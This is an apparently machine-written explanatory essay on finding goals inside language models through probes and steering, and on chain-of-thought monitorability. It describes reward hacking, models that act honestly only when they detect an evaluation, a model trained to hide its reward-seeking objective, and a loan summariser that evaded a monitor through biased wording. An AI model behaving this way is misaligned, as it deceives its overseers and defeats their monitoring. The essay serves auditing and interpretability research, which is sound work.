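# Finding Goals Inside Language Models, and Building Models That Reason Transparently

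## Language models, their internals and two ways to learn their goals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which browse the web, write code and operate computers with little supervision. A model's goals matter more as people give it longer tasks, but developers can't look those goals up anywhere. Developers design the training process, and the model's abilities emerge from it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities.

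Some researchers have responded by trying to read a model's goals from the numbers it computes internally. Others are trying to build models that reason in text people can follow.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. One example is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. The figures here come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

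Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. The model replaces each token with a list of 2,880 numbers, and these lists pass through 24 layers in order. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. For each token, the attention part computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. The feed-forward part works on each token separately.

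Neither part replaces the list of numbers it receives. Each adds to it. In the compact form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, one layer does this:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the list for one token after layer l, aₗ is what attention contributed and fₗ is what the feed-forward part contributed. After the last layer the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

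An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running sum that all the layers add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer removes it, so a layer can use what any earlier one computed. The paper also considers a transformer with no layers, which could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but couldn't use any words before "Barack". A model's use of context therefore depends on what its layers add to the stream. If a model has a goal that shapes its answers, the goal must also affect what the layers add, which is why researchers look for goals in activations.

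A model's internals are hard to interpret, partly because the residual stream combines the outputs of so many neurons (the model's basic computing units). A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. A single number in an activation is therefore unlikely to stand for a single idea.

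Adding a vector to the residual stream doesn't necessarily change the output in proportion, even though layers only add to the stream. As the technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, every later layer responds to the change in a non-linear way. Methods that read or edit activations may still work well, but only experiments can show that they do. Some recent models no longer have a single stream. The DeepSeek-V4 models, released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026), keep several streams side by side and mix them at every layer. Most interpretability tools assume just one, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue*.

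### How training shapes behaviour without a written goal

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across conversations, but the model computes new activations for every token.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model on a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, honest or dishonest, because its training data contained both.

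Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers first, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output is scored, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For conversation, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements. For mathematics and code, it can come from a program that checks the answer.

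DeepSeek (2025) described an unusually bare version of this when it introduced DeepSeek-R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero. The company took a pretrained model, skipped the fine-tuning, and rewarded it for only two things: a correct final answer, and putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. For each question the model produced 16 outputs. The algorithm compared the reward r of each output with the rest of its group:

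Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

It then adjusted the weights to make outputs with a positive A more likely and outputs with a negative A less likely, within limits on the size of each update. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct output and −0.6 for each wrong one. The same A applies to the whole output, including the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through muddled reasoning is reinforced as strongly as one reached through sound reasoning.

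R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although DeepSeek had not taught it to, it also began to write much longer outputs, and to check its own work and try alternative approaches, often after writing the word "wait".

The reward is a number outside the model that determines how the weights change, and the training procedure doesn't specify a goal for the model. The trained model might aim to solve the problem or to produce whatever the checker accepts, or it might have a set of habits that no short description fits. These possibilities can lead to different behavior. DeepSeek found that prolonged training against a reward model could lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A modern model's training also usually involves more than one reward. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as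 mathematics and coding, each with its own rewards, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it intends them to have. Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, call Anthropic's training methods imperfect and imprecise, and expect that parts of Claude's character will not match the document. Because the document records only what Anthropic intended, someone still has to find out what the model learned.

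### Reasoning models and the chain of thought

R1-Zero is a reasoning model, which means that its training leads it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on a coffee bean. On harder problems, the chain of thought can get very long. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each problem in a mathematics competition. The model puts this text in a separate channel from the final answer, so an application can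 store it or hide it.

The chain of thought is part of the model's output, though it is natural to call it the model's thinking. The model computes activations for every token of it, and these are much larger than the token itself. Each token of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning is one choice out of 201,088, so it carries at most about 18 bits of information. To make that choice, the model uses 2,880 numbers at each of 24 layers, about 69,000 in all. The chain of thought is usually in a human language, while activations must be translated before anyone can understand them.

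The model does use the text in its computation, though. In a standard transformer, a result that appears at layer 20 can reach later tokens only from layer 21 upwards. To process that result through all the layers, the model has to write it down. Long, step-by-step work therefore tends to pass through the text, where people can read it. Short computations don't have to, and the text may leave out or misstate what drove an answer.

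### A model that behaves well in order to pass

Suppose a developer tests whether a coding model cheats by giving it a programming task it cannot finish and the ability to edit the automatic checks so that broken code would pass. The model leaves the checks alone and reports that it failed. This is the right behaviour, but it has at least two possible explanations. Training may have given the model a stable disposition to report its work honestly. It may instead have given the model the aim of scoring well in evaluations, and the model was honest because it recognised the task as an evaluation in which honesty would score well. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. The difference would show only later, when the model works on a customer's code and nothing suggests that anyone is grading it.

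Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares judging a model by its behavior to King Lear's dividing his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him. It calls a model that behaves well in pursuit of a hidden goal "right for the wrong reasons". More behavioral tests would not reveal the model's reasons, because good and bad reasons can produce the same behavior. The problem is also becoming more practical, because models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

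Anthropic proposes alignment audits, which are systematic investigations into whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours, including ones it does not disclose. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might question the model, give it a role to play, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues. White-box methods also use the model's activations or weights. Reading a chain of thought is a black-box method because the text is an output, but outsiders often cannot see the raw text. Developers have reasons to withhold it, including the risk that competitors will train their own models on it.

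Auditors also need to know whether their methods work, but they cannot check their conclusions about an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species, such as the fruit fly, that laboratories study in place of others. Anthropic trained one such model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, and never to admit the reason. Auditors who did not know about this training could then investigate the model, and the people who had trained it could check the auditors' conclusions. The weakness of this approach is that a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

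### What each response would have to deliver

Reading a model's goals from its internals is part of interpretability research. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can take the network apart into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal. Or they can start with a concept, such as deception, and search the activations for something that corresponds to it. With either approach, they cannot assume that a model solves problems as a person would. Researchers who examined a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, found that it used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, whereas a person would add the numbers and wrap around.

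Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. This standard is hard to meet for goals. In the coding example, finding a representation of a grader in the model's activations would prove little, because a model can represent graders without aiming for high marks. An investigator would have to show that the representation changes what the model does, and then predict its behaviour in a situation nobody had tried. A real audit is harder still, because the auditor does not know what the objective is, or whether there is one. The method has to find goals that nobody thought to look for, without reporting goals in models that have none.

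The other response is to make the reasoning readable from the start. Machine learning researchers have long built models simple enough to inspect, such as decision trees. With language models, developers can instead train the chain of thought itself, or choose an architecture that keeps reasoning in the open. They might have to, because a chain of thought can otherwise become hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward depends only on the language of the words, so a chain of thought in fluent English can still leave out the reason for an action.

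Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions that readable reasoning has to meet before anyone can rely on it for oversight:

1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. It is in language that people can read.
3. It reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
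5. That monitor does better than one that sees only the model's actions.

A failure in an early condition undermines the later ones. For hidden objectives, the third condition matters most, because a model can write pages of clear, relevant reasoning but omit the one consideration that would reveal its aim. A monitor reading that reasoning would find nothing suspicious.

Whether the conditions hold depends largely on developers' choices, and the trend in 2026 has been unfavourable. Leading models still write out their reasoning, but Davies and Bearman record that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty in monitoring it. They also record that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra. If a model wrote down less of its reasoning, interpretability researchers could still study its activations, provided the developer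 gave them access.

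## What would count as a goal inside a network

A researcher who searches a model's activations for its goals needs some idea of what a goal would look like there. In the loosest sense, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, and goal-directedness is the degree to which the system behaves that way. These definitions don't specify what inside the system produces the tendency. At least four rival accounts do, and an interpretability researcher would look for something different under each.

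### Four accounts of what there is to find

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most literal account. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training also searches, over possible weights, and may produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls the objective of this second search the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies it, so it can differ from the training objective. If developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, the agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Nobody will see the difference until it enters a maze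 with blue doors and other red objects.

On this account, researchers would use interpretability tools to look for the parts of a network that generate candidate plans, the parts that score them, and the standard used for scoring. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a network may have a coherent objective without using search, and that search may not guarantee one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked for less. Under what he called the intentional stance, a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict its behaviour. On the reading in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), this roughly means that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. For a single decision, it is:

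MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, n is the number of options, and π_β(a) is the probability of that action if the system pursues the proposed goal with competence β. The score is therefore how much better the goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting version of "it wants cheese" has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese and one that always ran away from it would both score the maximum of 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

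A low score may only mean that the system is bad at the task. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a correction by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who first estimate a model's abilities and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have achieved with them.

Dennett's account gives an interpretability tool no particular object to find. Activations are simply further evidence for predicting what the model will do.

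A third possibility is that a model has no overall objective, only a set of drives that different contexts activate. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms work this way, following heuristics that natural selection has built in. Some behaviour of language models looks similar. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues found that an agent in a grid world sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing. A researcher who held this view would look for what triggers each drive and what settles conflicts between drives. "It wants approval" might then describe the model well in ordinary conversation but poorly elsewhere.

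In the fourth account, goals belong to a character the model simulates. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic start from the fact that predicting a story requires modelling what its characters want. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data, and that post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this persona.

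This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also start to express a wish to harm people. The two have little to do with each other as skills, but someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour does not appear. Internal evidence also comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in which researchers found a direction in the activations that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The misbehaviour increased when they amplified this direction and decreased when they suppressed it.

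On this account, a tool should look for representations of character traits. That would make the search easier, because pretraining data is full of labelled examples of ambition, resentment and deceit. Marks and colleagues caution that representations surviving from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret. If so, current tools would seem to explain more of the model than they do.

They are also unsure how complete the account is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism switches between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, for most questions, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when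 the Olympics come up. A search for a lying persona would find nothing, because neither one lies, but the system as a whole would still conceal what it knows.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes when it continues a user's message. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the user would ask for a harmless task, and tails meant the user would ask for help poisoning a water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

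### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, but too many rewards fit. A reward of zero for every outcome explains any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward makes no observable difference. A reward of 1 for whatever the system in fact does also fits, and by that standard even a bottle cap would count as perfectly optimising a goal.

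Analysts get useful answers about an agent's goals by making assumptions about how competent it is and which rewards are plausible, and the answers are only as reliable as those assumptions. Arghal and colleagues say experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees its whole environment, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design the situations it faces. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions.

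Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is to help as many patients as possible. It has learned, correctly, that treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. It then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of how blood pressure, treatment and outcome are related both fit everything the AI has done or seen. In one, B would help 80% of the new patients and A 20%, while in the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. The AI could have learned either model, and its past behaviour doesn't show which.

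They also calculate how large the uncertainty is. The preference gap is the AI's expected utility from one option minus its expected utility from another. Here it lies between −1 and 1. An observer can rule out an option only if some alternative beats it under every world model that fits the data. In the example, the gap in favour of B could be as low as −0.4, and the gap in favour of A as low as −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either option.

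Now suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real marker at least 90% of the time when the marker is good. The lowest possible values fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's notion relates to the real marker, both fall to −1, and past behaviour gives no information. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range. All of this assumes that the system maximises expected utility under a consistent world model, which a language model may not do. When Bellot and colleagues allow for a less exact maximiser, it becomes harder to rule anything out.

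The choice of test situations matters just as much. Suppose three assistants all know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One values truth, another the user's approval, and the third a high grade. A user asks each for the capital in five situations.

| Situation | Values truth | Values approval | Values a high grade | Who stands apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user wants the right answer and the grader's answer key is correct | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Nobody |
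| 2. The user insists on Sydney and the key is correct | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | **Approval** |
| 3. The user wants the right answer and the key wrongly lists Melbourne | Canberra | Canberra | Melbourne | **Grade** |
| 4. The user insists on Sydney and the user's rating is the grade | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | **Truth** |
| 5. The user insists on Sydney and the key wrongly lists Melbourne | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | **All three** |

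Training in situation 1 would reward all three equally. An auditor who added situation 2 would catch the flatterer but miss the grade-seeker. To tell all three apart, the auditor needs situation 5, or any two of situations 2, 3 and 4.

The table also assumes that the auditor knows what each assistant believes. If the grade-seeker suspects in situation 5 that the faulty key is bait and that the real examiner rewards honesty, it will answer "Canberra", just as the assistant that values truth would. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the general problem. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often guess the third. An observer can fairly safely assume that an animal is hungry or afraid, and work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer knows neither the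 beliefs nor the desires, and changing the prompt may change the beliefs.

It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now. "The user's approval" could likewise mean this user's approval today, high ratings in general, or avoiding complaints. A longer table would separate some of these, but it could never cover every variant.

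### What behavioural inference can recover

Partial answers can still be useful. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin present Obj-Disco, a method for finding out what a training process has been rewarding. It needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It then builds a list of objectives in plain English, one at a time:

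1. It finds prompts where the current list does the worst job of explaining the reward.
2. A second language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed over training and proposes objectives that might account for the change.
3. The method picks the proposal that leaves the least reward unexplained.
4. Other language models check that the description is clear enough to score answers by, and the method keeps the objective only if its scores also follow a predictable trend over training.

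The result is a weighted list. For a reward model intended to encourage helpfulness, one run found more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and, though nobody had asked for it, greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

Chen and colleagues tested the lists by training new models on them. When scored with the original reward, these models consistently earned more than 90% of what models trained on that reward earned. They also ran the method 34 times on the helpfulness reward model, and it found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of runs. The rate was 20.6% for a simpler open-ended method and 44.1% for a fixed list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance.

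The results were less impressive in tests with human participants. People who saw sample answers and four possible objectives picked the right objective 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another test, participants chose which of four models gave answers most like the original model's. They picked the Obj-Disco model 35.6% of the time and the runner-up 27.1%.

The 90% figure is good evidence about what training rewarded but much weaker evidence about the trained model's goals, since all three assistants in situation 1 would earn full reward. An auditor with only the finished model could not use the method.

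### Three tests for a goal representation

A model can represent a goal without having it, as with the grader in the earlier coding example. All three assistants might represent the truth, the user's opinion and the answer key. A model that continues a story about a scheming colleague has to represent his scheme.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify a goal. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents a war breaking out may believe that this has happened or may be aiming to cause it. A candidate for a goal representation should therefore pass three tests.

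**It can be decoded.** A researcher should be able to tell from the model's internals which goal is active, including on examples not used to build the decoder. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this is possible in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways. This is a problem for a universal goal detector that reads raw weights, but less of a problem for a decoder that reads activations inside one model, where the same weights process every input.

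**It causes behaviour.** If a researcher alters the representation, the model's behaviour should change as expected for that goal. Suppressing a desire for approval should change the flatterer's answers in situations 2, 4 and 5 but not in situations 1 and 3. The pattern of changes matters because beliefs also cause behaviour. Erasing the knowledge that Canberra is the capital would change the truthful assistant's answers in every row, although its goal would stay the same. Character traits pass a simple version of this test. Marks and colleagues report that adding features for sycophancy or secrecy to a model's activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive.

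**It holds across contexts.** The representation should keep predicting and causing behaviour in new situations, including ones where nothing suggests that the model is being tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using this test to separate true goals from spurious ones, such as seeking red things in a maze where the doors are red. The four accounts lead to different expectations. If a model is a bundle of drives, no candidate will pass in every context, and researchers can at most map where each drive operates. If goals belong to a persona, they should hold as long as the model stays in character and may disappear when it slips into another persona.

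### Whether any single state answers to the word

All three tests assume that there is something to find. Smith and colleagues question this in the case of deception, a term that covers very different things. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, without considering what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's mind. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog. Smith and colleagues expect such reflexes to have separate mechanisms with little in common, so a detector built on one kind of deception may miss another.

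Real cases can be hard to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to get past the monitor or had picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues also share much of Dennett's view, so they allow that a model could be well described as having a belief or an intention even if no accessible internal state corresponds to it.

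Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese by tracking only something yellow, with nothing in its head that represents cheese. This seems less damaging for an auditor, because an auditor who found "yellow" in the mouse's internals could predict that it would also chase a lemon.

Chalmers had already proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, that doesn't require a single state for each goal. It aims to describe a system in terms of propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with a stance towards it, such as belief, desire or supposition. Some attitudes are active, and in a network these would be in the activations. Others are dormant, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and would be in the weights. A search of activations could therefore miss a goal that nothing in the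 conversation had activated.

Chalmers borrows his method from work on radical interpretation, the philosophical problem of how to work out someone's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could do this from behaviour alone, and David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person as well. A researcher with access to a model's activations is closer to Lewis's interpreter, and can look for the set of beliefs and goals that best fits the whole system. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI and that researchers may have to design better categories. He would count even a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims for 70 as having attitudes in a generalised sense, which avoids the question of whether it has a mind.

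The long-term ambition is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a coding model that reports its failure honestly, the log might show that it believes the task is impossible and that someone is grading, and that its goal is either to inform the user or to score well. Chalmers expects at least partial progress. He notes that existing work has concentrated on belief and knowledge and paid little attention to other attitudes. These include desire, the attitude an auditor looking for hidden objectives most needs to detect.

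## Probes and steering as tests for goal information

Nobody can yet log all of a model's attitudes, but researchers can test for one piece of this information at a time. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact from the model's activations. If the probe works, they can edit the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a language model is finding its way through mazes, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations record which side the exit is on. The researcher would:

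1. Run the model on a few thousand mazes and save its activation at one layer and one token in each.
2. Label each activation 1 if the exit is on the left and 0 if it is on the right.
3. Fit one weight for each number in the activation, adjusting the weights until the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible.
4. Test the probe on new mazes, and compare it with a second probe that sees only the maze.

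If the second probe does just as well, the first may be working out the answer for itself instead of finding it in the model. The probe computes:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is the vector of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the exit is on the left. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the average activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) when the exit is on the left and (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) when it is on the right. Suppose also that fitting gives w = (0.8, −0.4, 0) and b = −1. The third number is the same in both cases, so its weight is zero. For the first activation, w · h + b is 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, and p is 0.73. For the second, it is 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = −1, and p is 0.27.

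A linear probe can only find information that lies along a single direction. Probes with a hidden layer can find more complicated patterns, but they are also better at computing an answer the model never computed.

### Why editing an activation shows more than reading it

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, the activations might record which side the exit is on simply because the prompt described the maze, while later layers choose a move in some other way.

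Steering tests for this. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get a vector v, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

In the example, v is (1.5, −2.0, 0). Adding it at α = 1 to the average "right" activation produces the average "left" one, so the probe's estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.73. This rise follows from arithmetic, so we learn nothing about the model from it. But if the model then reliably turns left when the exit is on the right, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, later layers must be responding to this direction.

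The steering strength α has to be chosen carefully. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and behaviours. As the strength increased, the intended trait typically became more pronounced and then faded, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer or only one of several copies of the information.

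### Agents in mazes and box puzzles

Much of the early work used small game-playing networks, whose goals are easy to see on a board. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the empty corner. A classifier using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork between the two routes, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

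About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose values tracked the cheese's position, and replaced them with values from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 channels often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways to track it. The agent looks most like a collection of drives, and the drive towards the cheese tends to prevail when the cheese is close.

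Sokoban is a harder test because it requires planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone. For each square of the board, their probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

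Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes' weight vectors to steer the agent onto the long one. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. At the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

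The gap between reading and using information was much larger on ordinary hard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained several probes on a similar agent and measured how often an edit changed its behaviour as intended. The F1 score below combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.

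| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Only the box probe found something that clearly drives the agent. Many of its failures came from edits that would have left a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the probe's success rate rose to 82.5%. Of the features in the table, the agent's next target is the closest to a goal, and editing it had the weakest effect.

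They also looked for a representation of each plan's quality and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the highest-scoring one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a Sokoban network, describes how plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative values at obstacles cut off dead ends. A researcher who expected a separate component that scores plans, as the most literal account of goals suggests, might have missed this process.

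### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model, gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes. They used ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

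The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seemed to be responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of trajectories. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't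 always override this association.

Arghal and colleagues saved activations at three layers, just before the model began its reasoning and just after it finished. They gave a probe one of these activations and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to predict whether the square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares. On 11×11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores its map non-linearly. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the linear probe just adds a contribution from the activation to one from the coordinates, which gives it little ability to represent the goal being in a particular place.

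The decoded maps were blurry. The better probe correctly labelled the goal square between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at placing walls.

The decoded maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may be errors about where things are. Some of these moves must be right on the decoded grid by chance, since several moves are often optimal at once. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which means the probe missed some of the information the model had.

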